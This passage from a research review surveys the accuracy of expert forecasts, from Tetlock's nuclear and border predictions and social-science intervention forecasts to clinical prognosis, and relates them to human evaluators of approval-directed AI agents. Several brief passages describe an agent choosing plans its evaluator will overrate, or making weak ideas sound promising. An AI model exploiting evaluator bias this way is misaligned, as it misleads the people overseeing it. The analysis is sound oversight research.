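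Tetlock had also asked a few experts for much longer forecasts, which came due in 2022, and he and his colleagues scored two sets of them. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions.

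Both subjects change slowly, and the researchers chose them to give forecasters a fair chance. Nobody can say who will be president in 25 years, but someone might know which countries are likely to build a bomb. These are the average Brier scores:

| | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
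| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Always predicting the true rate of change | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The last rule had an unfair advantage, since nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how often these events would happen. Specialists in nuclear proliferation still beat it easily over 10 and 25 years, and they also beat the other forecasters, who were well-educated generalists. Specialists in borders had no advantage over generalists, and errors about borders grew about two and a half times as fast with each added year.

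The nuclear specialists did better mainly because they were better at distinguishing countries that would declare themselves nuclear powers from those that wouldn't. Over 25 years, they gave an average chance of 72 percent to countries that did and 9 percent to those that didn't, while the generalists' averages were 52 and 13 percent. When the specialists put the chance above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the generalists, so they weren't simply raising more alarms. On borders, the specialists' 25-year averages were only 37 percent for the changes that happened and 14 percent for those that didn't.

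One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers, and that "North Korea is 5 to 10 years away." India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear specialists did better because building a bomb follows well-understood engineering, while no comparable science explains when borders move. If so, an evaluator's foresight depends less on the number of years than on how well anyone understands the process. For example, a chemist might foresee lead in the water eighteen months after the switch, while a political scientist might not foresee a protest about it one year ahead.

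However, the study had only 13 participants in 1988, four of them nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997, eleven of them nuclear specialists. The 25-year nuclear results include just five positive outcomes from three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea each count twice. A specialist who was right about those three countries would look very accurate. The researchers also say they made accurate forecasting easier by asking easy questions in a calm period of history.

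The forecasters' task was unusually close to a rater's in one way. They spent about a minute on each country and couldn't choose a value between 0 and 10 percent, so 65 percent of all their answers were zero. Coarse rating scales also hide small risks, so an agent could prefer a slightly risky bridge to a safe detour.

The long-horizon forecasts also showed an error in how people add up risk. If an event has a constant 10 percent chance of happening in any five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41 percent. Most forecasters whose initial estimates were 10 percent or more raised their later estimates by less than this formula implies, though the nuclear specialists came closest. An evaluator who makes the same error could judge next year's risk correctly and still rate an action too highly when its risk builds up slowly.

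The average forecast beat the typical individual at every horizon, and averaging helped most at 25 years. At that horizon, a simple average also did slightly better than a more complex method that tries to combine what different people know. The researchers think this is because disagreements about the distant future are mostly noise. That favors an agent that predicts the average rating of many evaluators, although averaging can't correct errors the evaluators share.

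Forecasts of rare disasters are harder to judge. The nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5 percent, and the others put it at 13 percent. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. Had one broken out between 1997 and 2007, they would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73, and nobody can tell from one run of history whether they were wise or lucky. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions because it penalizes complacency more than the Brier score does. Lower is better on both scores. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1 percent chance gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a logarithmic score of 4.6, while one who gave it 10 percent gets 0.81 and 2.3.

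### Why there is so little other long-range evidence

People have made thousands of other long-range forecasts, but Muehlhauser found it hard to learn much from them. Many are too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate "reliable" was. Others are precise but hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the count depends on where each city's boundary is drawn, and the sources Muehlhauser's contractors found didn't cover that exact year.

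Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, so a forecaster who was right half the time might have been overconfident or well calibrated. Few studies compared forecasts with a simple rule, and without that comparison we can't tell whether accurate forecasters were skilled or had easy questions. Since hardly anyone planned to check the results, forecasters had little reason to be careful.

Muehlhauser also compared Tetlock's questions with his own organization's forecasts about grants, which are relevant here because a grant is an action that someone approves in advance. Staff who investigate a grant write their forecasts quickly while filling in a template. The forecasts are often imprecise, because what matters most to the decision is too hard to define, and staff rarely have clear base rates. Muehlhauser thought these conditions alone might make the forecasts less accurate than those in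 Tetlock's study. On the other hand, many of his colleagues had trained in calibration, and some grants depended on stable trends continuing. People who rate an AI agent's actions are likely to face the same disadvantages, and often lack calibration training.

### When the trend breaks

Knowing why something happens doesn't always help people predict it. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) gave teams of social scientists more than three years of monthly US data on twelve measures, including life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias. In May 2020, 86 teams predicted the next twelve months. Six months later, 120 teams made new or updated forecasts with more data.

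The organizers compared the scientists with 802 members of the public and with three simple statistical methods: the historical average, a random walk (which starts from the latest value and adds random changes like those in the past) and a straight trend line. On average, the scientists did no better than the public. They were more accurate on four of the twelve measures, but the evidence was substantial only for life satisfaction. The scientists beat all three methods on one measure in the first tournament and on five in the second. For polarization in the second tournament, the trend line was clearly more accurate than the scientists.

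The first year of a pandemic was an unusual time to forecast, and past data may have been less useful to everyone, but that is also when people would most want expertise to help. Scientists did better if they had published on the subject, worked in interdisciplinary teams, used simpler models and relied on past data. Only one of the top teams from the first tournament was among the winners of the second, so the evidence of lasting skill is much weaker than what the Good Judgment Project found.

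Forecasts of AI progress also test how accurate forecasters are when change speeds up. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about threats to humanity and related technologies. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

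The same people expected too much of climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. A developer therefore can't correct for poor foresight with one general adjustment, such as assuming that people always underestimate change.

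Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat a rule that predicted no change or a rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

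One-year forecasts were more accurate, at least for test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, was 40 percent, and the best AI scored 40.7. Their forecasts were too low on a cybersecurity test (62 percent, against an actual 82) and somewhat too high on a programming test (88 percent, against an actual 81). They were less accurate about AI's effects in the world. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion, and they overestimated by about a factor of three how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

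Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data on these effects to extrapolate from. An evaluator usually has to predict effects of this kind, such as whether a program will be useful to the people who asked for it, and not just whether it will pass a test. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees a similar pattern in a well-known 2021 scenario of AI's future, in which the technical predictions mostly held up but the political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

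By 2026, even forecasts a few months ahead were falling behind AI progress. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks that an AI can complete with 80 percent success, where length is the time a human expert would take. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey, run from April 20 to May 11, in which the median expert predicted that the best AI would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. It also reports that METR published a result of 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed.

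AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In late 2024, the median prediction among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in about 2054. Their example was the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions chosen in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize. A year later, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, as Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

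Formal validation of the solution could take several years. If it holds up, the 60 percent forecast for 2040 will get a respectable Brier score of 0.16, which doesn't reflect that the event happened about fourteen years before the deadline. Todd's forecast of a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027 would get a much worse 0.86. Such an error in timing could matter a great deal for an evaluator, because someone who correctly expects a harm, but not until 2040, may approve an action that causes it next year.

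Todd thinks his early forecasts were too low because he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, but the forecast will usually be too slow if the new trend continues. People who expected faster change also misjudged the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. But by November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later, which they called "very unexpected."

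Developers could look for good long-range evaluators by testing people on short-range questions. In the 25-year study, the nuclear specialists who led at five years still led at 25. But the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between its participants' accuracy on the questions settled so far and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The most and least accurate forecasters held much the same range of views. Nobody will know for decades which views were right, so short-range accuracy may still prove to predict long-range accuracy. For now, choosing evaluators by their short-range scores wouldn't settle how dangerous they should rate an action whose worst effects might be decades away.

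## Expert predictions of what an intervention will do

Evaluators need to predict the difference an action will make. *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a proposal on the grant-funding site Manifund, calls such predictions "impact" forecasts. Randomized trials make it possible to check them. Researchers assign people at random to receive an intervention or go without it, and the difference between the two groups' results is the effect. If experts predict that effect before they see the results, their forecasts are the closest human equivalent of approval that we can compare with a known answer.

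### Fifty-three thousand forecasts

The Social Science Prediction Platform is a website where researchers describe a study and invite others to predict what it will find. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzes all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results to compare with the forecasts. The platform reports more than 4,700 forecasters.

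Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still "quite predictive" of the real effect. In a thread about the paper, Vivalt advised policymakers and funders to collect forecasts and then shrink the predicted effects by about half.

An agent that relied on such forecasts would order its options fairly well but act too often, because doing nothing is the one option whose effect nobody exaggerates. If all the predicted effects are twice the real ones, their order doesn't change. But costs are usually easier to predict than benefits, so doubling the benefits also favors large, expensive actions over small, cheap ones. In this invented example, all the figures are on one scale:

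| Option | Predicted benefit | Cost | Predicted net | Real benefit | Real net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large program | 10 | 6 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Small program | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent chooses the large program, which is worse than doing nothing. If it first halved the predicted benefits, it would choose the small one.

Academics predicted more accurately than other people, but expertise in a study's own field didn't help. A paid panel of regular forecasters did better than other users, and people who were accurate on one study tended to be accurate on others.

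Higher confidence was associated with lower accuracy, as it was among Tetlock's hedgehogs. Vivalt explains that some people are both overconfident and bad at forecasting. Among one person's forecasts, the more confident ones are slightly more accurate. A developer could therefore compare each rater's confidence with that rater's usual level, though the benefit would be small.

### Fifteen predictions about one task

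One large experiment shows more precisely how expertise affects the size and the order of predictions. DellaVigna and Pope (2016, *Predicting Experimental Results*) paid nearly 10,000 online workers to alternate between pressing two keys for ten minutes. Roughly 550 workers did each of 18 versions of the task, which differed by about one paragraph of instructions. Some versions offered more money or later payment, while others included a donation to charity or information about how well other people had done.

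The researchers showed 208 economists and psychologists the results for three simple pay rates and asked them to predict the results of the other 15 treatments. The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the real results and missed by about 5 percent of the average score. Individual experts missed by 8 percent on average, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96 percent of the individual experts.

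Individual experts were much worse at ranking the 15 versions than the average of all the experts. The rank correlation with the results was about 0.4 for a single expert's forecasts and 0.83 for the average forecasts, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than a random one.

Undergraduates, business students and online workers ranked the versions as well as the experts did, and the online workers' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results. All three groups were worse than the experts at predicting the size of the results, mainly because they misjudged how many keys people would press overall. Since that error affects every option, it would hardly matter to an agent choosing among the 15 versions.

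Experts with more seniority or citations weren't more accurate, though the experts had expected the most-cited among them to do best. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and having written a paper on the idea behind a version of the task made no difference. Accuracy on one version did predict accuracy on another, so a developer would learn more from giving evaluators a few test questions than from reading their résumés.

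Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, predicted the same outcomes by drawing a line through the three results the experts had seen, assuming that people respond only to how much they expect to earn. These predictions were at least as accurate as a typical expert's. The experts knew of many psychological effects and overestimated all of them. For example, they expected a two-week delay in payment to lower the average score by 71 points, but the score fell by 25, from 2,029 to 2,004.

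### Choosing the better of two policies

*Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, by the economist Otis, tested whether experts can predict which of two policies will do more good, a decision that an approval-directed agent has to make about its actions. Otis combined seven large randomized experiments, including cash transfers and psychotherapy in Kenya, job training in Jordan and vaccination campaigns in Sweden. A separate group of experts, mostly economics faculty and PhD students, had predicted the effects in each experiment. The combined data covered 863 forecasters and 161 pairs of policies.

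In one pair of interventions, Swedes received either about $24 for getting a COVID-19 vaccine or information about its safety and effectiveness. The money raised the vaccination rate by just over 4 percentage points and the information by 0.7. Only 55 percent of individual experts predicted that the money would have a larger effect. But when the predictions of ten randomly chosen experts were averaged, the predicted effect was larger for the money 95 percent of the time, and with thirty experts it nearly always was.

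Across all seven experiments, single experts were right about 65 percent of the time, groups of ten about 82 percent, and groups of thirty 86 percent. For pairs whose effects clearly differed, groups of thirty reached 92 percent.

These percentages can be converted into validities. If ratings and real effects follow a joint normal distribution with validity r, the ratings order a random pair correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. For a validity of 0.5, this probability is two thirds.

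| Whose forecast | Pairs in the right order | Equivalent validity |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 65% | 0.45 |
| Average of 10 experts | 82% | 0.84 |
| Average of 30 experts | 86% | 0.90 |

DellaVigna and Pope's rank correlation of 0.4 for individual experts means that one expert puts about 64 percent of pairs in the right order, which is close to the result from the other, quite different set of experiments. At these levels of accuracy, an agent that takes the top-rated of ten options would gain about 0.7 standard deviations over a random pick by relying on one expert, and about 1.3 by relying on the average rating of ten experts.

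Those gains may be overstated. One of Otis's seven experiments compared ways of encouraging Americans to wear masks, and in it individual experts did little better than chance. A much broader review, *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025), gathered 104 papers with forecasts from more than 41,000 people. It tested six ways of combining forecasts to choose between two policies, such as taking the mean or counting how many forecasters preferred each policy, and only some of the six beat random guessing.

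Otis pointed out that averaging also makes a group more certain of a wrong answer when most of its members lean the wrong way. Evans and colleagues give an example from a study in which researchers handed "lost" wallets to strangers and counted how many were returned to their owners.

| | No money | $13 | $94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 69% | 69% | 66% |
| Wallets returned | 39% | 57% | 66% |

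The economists exactly predicted the return rate for the wallets with the most money. But they expected more money to make people slightly less likely to return a wallet, and it made them much more likely to do so.

### When "no effect" is the better forecast

Experts looked worst in a megastudy of 61,293 members of an American gym chain. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines a megastudy as a field experiment that tests many treatments at once on one large group of people. According to *Megastudies*, a review of the method, small teams drawn from 30 scientists at 15 universities designed the programs to get people to exercise more for four weeks.

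The organizers asked 90 practitioners from behavioral science companies to predict the effect of each of 53 programs. On average, the practitioners expected 2.5 extra gym visits a week, but the average program produced about one extra visit every six weeks. In Bowen's analysis, the practitioners significantly overestimated the effects of all 53 programs. Their average squared error was 6.02, compared with 0.03 for predicting no effect every time.

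Some programs were clearly worth choosing, though. The best one gave members small rewards for coming back after a missed workout and increased weekly visits by up to 27 percent, according to *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression*. Squared error mostly measured how much the practitioners exaggerated in general, so their very poor score doesn't show whether they could have picked out the best program, but it does show that they would have approved nearly any program. If a program had to add at least one visit a week to be worth running, an agent that trusted their forecasts would run the average program, which added only a sixth of a visit.

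Bowen found the same exaggeration in two other sets of trials. The last column tests Vivalt's advice to halve the forecasts.

| What forecasters predicted | Average forecast | Average result | Half the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 gym programs (extra visits a week) | 2.5 | about 0.17 | 1.25 |
| 22 text-message reminders (extra flu shots per 100 people) | 4.5 | 2.1 | 2.25 |
| 126 trials by nudge units (percentage points) | 4.98 | 1.61 | 2.49 |

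Halving the forecasts works well for the text messages, but the forecast for the gym programs is still about seven times too high. A developer would need a separate correction for each kind of action, based on how similar actions had turned out.

Nudge units are teams that try to influence behavior through small changes, such as rewording a letter. Their trials are informative because someone had already judged each intervention worth running. That judgment was partly justified, since the average intervention did change behavior in the intended direction. But the 237 behavioral scientists who forecast the effects expected an average effect about three times as large. Those who had run more than five such trials still overestimated the effects by 2.2 percentage points. Their error was smaller than that of people who had run none, but the difference could be due to chance.

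Forecasts about whether published psychology studies will hold up when other researchers repeat them are also too optimistic, but they help show which studies are more likely to hold up. Psychologists gave the average study a 54 percent chance, but the actual rate was about 32 percent. In Bowen's comparison, they scored worse than someone who gave every study a 50 percent chance. Yet Evans and colleagues found that average survey forecasts had a correlation of 0.47 with whether studies held up.

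Bowen suggests that forecasters exaggerate because they concentrate on the treatment. A forecaster who is asked how a message will change gym visits thinks about the message and may overlook work schedules, moods, diet and the weather, which also affect whether people go. People who rate an agent's proposals are likely to make the same mistake, because a proposal describes the action in detail but leaves out most of the other influences on the result.

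### Predicting which AI research will work

AI research is a practical field for studying expert predictions, because experiments can show within days or weeks which of two methods works better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of methods from published papers that had tried both on the same tests. One pair might be two ways to make a chatbot break its own rules. The correct prediction was the method that did better on more of the tests.

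The researchers recruited 25 specialists in language technology and assigned five to each of five topics, which together covered 45 pairs of methods. The specialists read descriptions of both methods in a pair and spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. The majority view of the five was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 percent). The best specialist in each topic got 60.0 percent. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers, and this version got 64.4 percent.

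These figures are imprecise because they come from only 45 pairs. If the majority's score is typical, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 63 percent. The pairs were also harder than average, since the trained model got 77 percent on the full set of 1,585.

The 60 percent figure is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because the researchers identified the best specialists by their scores on the same pairs. If five people guessed on nine pairs by tossing coins, the best would get about 69 percent right on average. So these results don't show that any of the specialists could do the task.

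The specialists shared some opinions, but these didn't help them predict. Each agreed with the majority of their group 75.1 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for people tossing coins. One shared opinion may have been a preference for sophisticated methods. Wen and colleagues report that people were often misled when the more mathematically complex method of a pair was the worse one. An agent trained on such ratings would learn to propose complicated methods whether or not they worked.

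Groups may have done so much better in Otis's experiments partly because some of his pairs contrasted very different policies, such as cash and psychotherapy, while two methods from the same AI paper often have similar aims and results. His groups also averaged their predicted effects, which takes into account how strongly each person favored an option, while a majority vote discards that information.

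Agents will increasingly propose their own actions, and *The Ideation-Execution Gap* provides evidence on how well experts judge AI proposals. Experts first rated research ideas written either by other experts or by a language model. Then 43 researchers each received one of these ideas at random, spent more than 100 hours carrying it out, and wrote a short paper. Expert reviewers judged the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

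The AI-written ideas lost significantly more of their earlier ratings on every measure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average changes:

| Rating | Change for AI-written ideas | Change for human-written ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the work began, experts gave the AI ideas an average of 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. Afterward, the averages were 4.13 for the AI ideas and 4.78 for the human ideas. The AI ideas no longer scored higher, and the final difference was too small to rule out chance.

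The experts judged the human ideas' average effectiveness almost perfectly but overrated the AI ideas by nearly two points, so their advance ratings favored the wrong group. This error is more serious for an agent than overrating every option equally. Reviewers also apply stricter standards once they see real experiments, but that should lower both groups' scores.

The optimizer's curse may account for part of the gap. The AI system generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic and kept those that a ranking program scored highest. If the program favored the same superficial features as the human experts, the ideas it selected would look better than they were. Language models may also be unusually good at making a weak idea sound promising. The study can't separate these explanations, but both would apply to an agent that searches through many plans and presents the one its evaluator will like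 most.

The outcome in this study was itself an expert opinion, which could be wrong about the research's lasting value. With 43 projects, a few unusual ones could also have shifted the averages. But the study assigned ideas to researchers at random, so better researchers couldn't choose the human ideas for themselves.

### What researchers test, and for how long

Nearly all of this evidence concerns actions that someone already considered promising. Researchers rarely spend money testing an intervention they expect to fail, and Bowen points out that they tend to study questions without obvious answers. This probably makes experts look worse at prediction than they are, because trials that include only reasonable plans can't show how well an evaluator tells reasonable plans from hopeless ones.

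If an agent considered thousands of plans, its evaluator would have many hopeless ones to reject, so the evaluator's overall accuracy might be higher than in these studies. But the agent acts only on the plan with the highest rating, which may be unlike anything researchers have tested. We can't use a validity of 0.45 among ordinary policies to judge how accurately an evaluator would rate a strange plan chosen for its appeal.

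Missing results could bias the figures too. DellaVigna and Vivalt had no results for 34 of their 100 projects. If researchers are slower to report disappointing findings, the real overestimates are larger than the measured ones. The pairs in Wen and colleagues' main test came from published papers, which leave out many methods that failed.

Most of the outcomes also arrived quickly. The key-pressing task took ten minutes and the gym programs lasted four weeks. A correct forecast over such a short period can still be a poor guide to whether an action is a good idea. Vivalt and other researchers gave some low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and others $50. The larger payments improved well-being in the first year, but after that the groups did not differ significantly. The negative effect on employment grew until near the end of the program. Vivalt said that a shorter study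 might have led to very different conclusions.

An evaluator who predicted the first year's results perfectly would therefore have overestimated the lasting improvement in well-being and underestimated the reduction in work. Shrinking the whole forecast wouldn't correct both errors, because the effect on well-being faded while the effect on work grew.

Few people have tried to forecast the effects of interventions over longer periods. In one test, 511 people predicted the short-run and long-run effects of seven randomized trials that had followed participants for at least five years. Experienced forecasters and academics were more accurate than members of the public, but neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks. Seven trials are too few to establish how quickly experts lose the ability to tell a better intervention from a worse one as they forecast further ahead.

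## Clinical judgment, statistical rules and models of the judge

Psychologists have compared professional judgment with simple formulas since the 1920s. They have found that a formula fitted to a judge's past ratings, without using any outcomes, often predicts outcomes better than the judge does. This finding applies directly to predicted approval.

### Meehl's comparison

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a clinician or a formula is better at combining facts about a person into a prediction, regardless of who collected the facts. Both receive the same facts, such as test scores and past convictions, and predict the same outcome, such as whether the person will commit another crime. The clinician weighs the facts mentally, while the formula combines them by a fixed rule, which researchers usually derive from earlier cases.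 In one early study, the formula predicted much better than the psychiatric staff did, even though its inputs were the staff's own vague impressions.

Meehl found about twenty such studies, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the clinician. Grove and colleagues (2000) later combined 136 studies of health and behavior and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Formulas clearly did better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians clearly did better in 6 to 16 percent. The rest were roughly ties. Meehl put the share of studies in which clinicians did better at no more than 5 percent, in a 1996 preface quoted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

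*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) lists a review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues among those that reached similar conclusions. The review covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, spanning 56 years. In the most rigorous studies, statistical methods were 13 percent more accurate than clinical judgment.

Most of these formulas came from cases with known outcomes, so Meehl's result supports training on outcomes when the outcomes of many similar cases are available. It is less useful for judging a new kind of action, because no such cases exist.

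### Whether the contest was fair

*Clinical versus statistical prediction*, a 2005 article on Meehl's contribution, credits him with showing that the contest between clinicians and formulas addressed a real problem, though some psychologists dismissed it as artificial. But the contest's conditions do suit formulas. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary’s Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that it requires a small set of outcomes and machine-readable data, and that it scores predictions only on average. That scoring gives an advantage to a rule designed to minimize average error.

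Average accuracy can also be the wrong goal. A doctor who orders ten unnecessary scans to avoid missing one tumor makes many false predictions but may still be acting sensibly. Few of the comparisons let readers separate missed illnesses from false alarms.

Another complaint is that clinicians normally choose what to look for, while many experiments hand them a list. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), which combined results from 259 judgment tasks, provides some support for this. Among tasks with more than three pieces of information, people's judgments had an average correlation of 0.62 with the outcome when they had to work out the information themselves, and 0.46 when the experimenter supplied it. But the two groups of tasks may have differed in other ways, and Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when they could draw on interviews.

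Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. A formula gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the movies tonight, but someone knows that he has just broken his leg. No formula can include every such fact, but clinicians who may overrule a formula tend to find exceptions too often. The real evaluator is most valuable to an approval-directed agent when a rare fact decides the case, which is also when a model trained on the evaluator's ordinary ratings has the least relevant data.

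### How well doctors foresee death

Doctors' forecasts of survival are easy to check, and in the best-known study of them, most were inaccurate. Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, telephoned doctors who had just referred patients to hospices in Chicago and asked how long each patient would live. Of the 468 forecasts they could check, only 20 percent were accurate to within about a third, while 63 percent were too optimistic and 17 percent too pessimistic.

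On average, the doctors' forecast was 5.3 times the patient's actual survival. Some extreme overestimates inflate that figure. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* gives the study's median forecast as 77 days, about three times the median survival of 24 days.

The correlation between forecast and actual survival was 0.28. If both followed a normal distribution, a doctor would put about 59 percent of pairs of patients in the right order, while Otis's individual experts did so for 65 percent of pairs of policies. Survival times are far from normally distributed, so the 59 percent is only a rough estimate. The patients were also all close to death, which made them harder to rank than patients in general.

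The most experienced doctors made more accurate forecasts, but doctors who had known a patient longer made less accurate ones. Christakis and Lamont suggest that a doctor with less personal investment might forecast better. By analogy, a developer might avoid evaluators who have a stake in an agent's success.

Later evidence is more favorable. Stone, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, asked doctors and nurses in England and Wales to estimate the probability that each of 1,833 patients with incurable cancer would survive to certain dates. The last row of this table shows the Brier score (lower is better) that someone would get by predicting the group's true survival rate for every patient.

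| | 7 days | 30 days | 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' average forecast of survival | 83.2% | 58.2% | 43.1% |
| Patients who survived | 86.3% | 60.3% | 43.2% |
| Doctors' Brier score | 0.070 | 0.169 | 0.183 |
| Brier score of the true survival rate | 0.118 | 0.239 | 0.245 |

The doctors' average predictions were almost exactly right, and the doctors could also distinguish between patients with better and worse chances of survival. Their advantage over predicting the overall survival rate for every patient fell from about 41 percent at 7 days to 25 percent at 60 days. When they predicted that a patient would die within a week, they were right 77 percent of the time, but they predicted only 37 percent of the deaths that occurred in that week.

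Several differences could explain why these doctors did better than those in Chicago. Most worked in palliative care, and two thirds of the forecasts came from doctors who had known the patient for less than a week. They also gave probabilities, whereas a doctor who must name a single number of days cannot express doubt.

Doctors can also be too pessimistic. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, eight oncologists underestimated survival for 43.5 percent of 200 patients and overestimated it for 23 percent. Their confidence in a forecast was not significantly related to its accuracy. A developer who corrected every doctor's forecast for optimism would have made these oncologists' forecasts worse.

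Many clinicians use a simpler test called the Surprise Question, asking themselves whether they would be surprised if a patient died in the next year. *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis* (Gupta, Burgess and colleagues, 2024) combined data on 68,829 patients and found that clinicians had identified about 69 percent of those who died. But an earlier review, cited in *Timely community palliative and end-of-life care*, found that only 37 percent of the patients clinicians identified died when expected. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 37 percent chance of dying should not be surprised by the death, so the clinicians weren't necessarily mistaken. A yes-or-no approval is similarly ambiguous, because an agent can't tell from a "yes" whether the evaluator expects success or only considers it possible.

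### What doctors expect treatment to achieve

An evaluator's job is closer to predicting what a drug will change than to predicting whether a patient will die. Hoffmann and Del Mar (2017), in *Clinicians' Expectations of the Benefits and Harms of Treatments, Screening, and Tests*, reviewed 48 studies of 13,011 clinicians. Most clinicians gave a correct estimate for only 3 of the 28 benefits and 9 of the 69 harms that researchers could check against a known answer.

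Clinicians' errors leaned toward approving treatment. Where the studies recorded the direction of error, most clinicians overestimated 7 of 22 benefits and underestimated 2. They underestimated 20 of 58 harms and overestimated 3. For most outcomes, there was no majority in either direction. *GPs’ understanding of the benefits and harms of treatments for long-term conditions*, a later survey, found that British family doctors overestimated both benefits and harms. Its explanation is that they see their patients again and so witness more side effects.

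Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Clinician Conceptualization of the Benefits of Treatments for Individual Patients*, gave 542 American clinicians descriptions of four patients. The clinicians estimated each patient's risk without treatment and the chance that treatment would prevent the bad outcome. These are the median answers:

| Treatment and outcome | Estimated risk without treatment | Estimated chance that treatment prevents it | Chance according to the evidence |
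|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin, stroke within 1 year | 5% | 50% | 0.2–1% |
| Bisphosphonate, hip fracture within 5 years | 10% | 40% | 0.1–0.4% |
| Blood pressure drugs, cardiovascular event within 5 years | 10% | 30% | 0–3.3% |
| Statin, cardiovascular event within 5 years | 10% | 20% | 0.3–2% |

The first two columns of numbers can't both be right, because a drug cannot prevent more strokes than would have happened. Between 60 and 70 percent of the clinicians made this error, depending on the patient. Many probably gave the relative reduction in risk. Warfarin prevents 39 to 50 percent of strokes, but a patient with a 1 percent risk has less than a 1 percent chance of benefiting. When the clinicians were asked an abstract question about 100 patients, their median answer was 2, close to the correct answer of 1.

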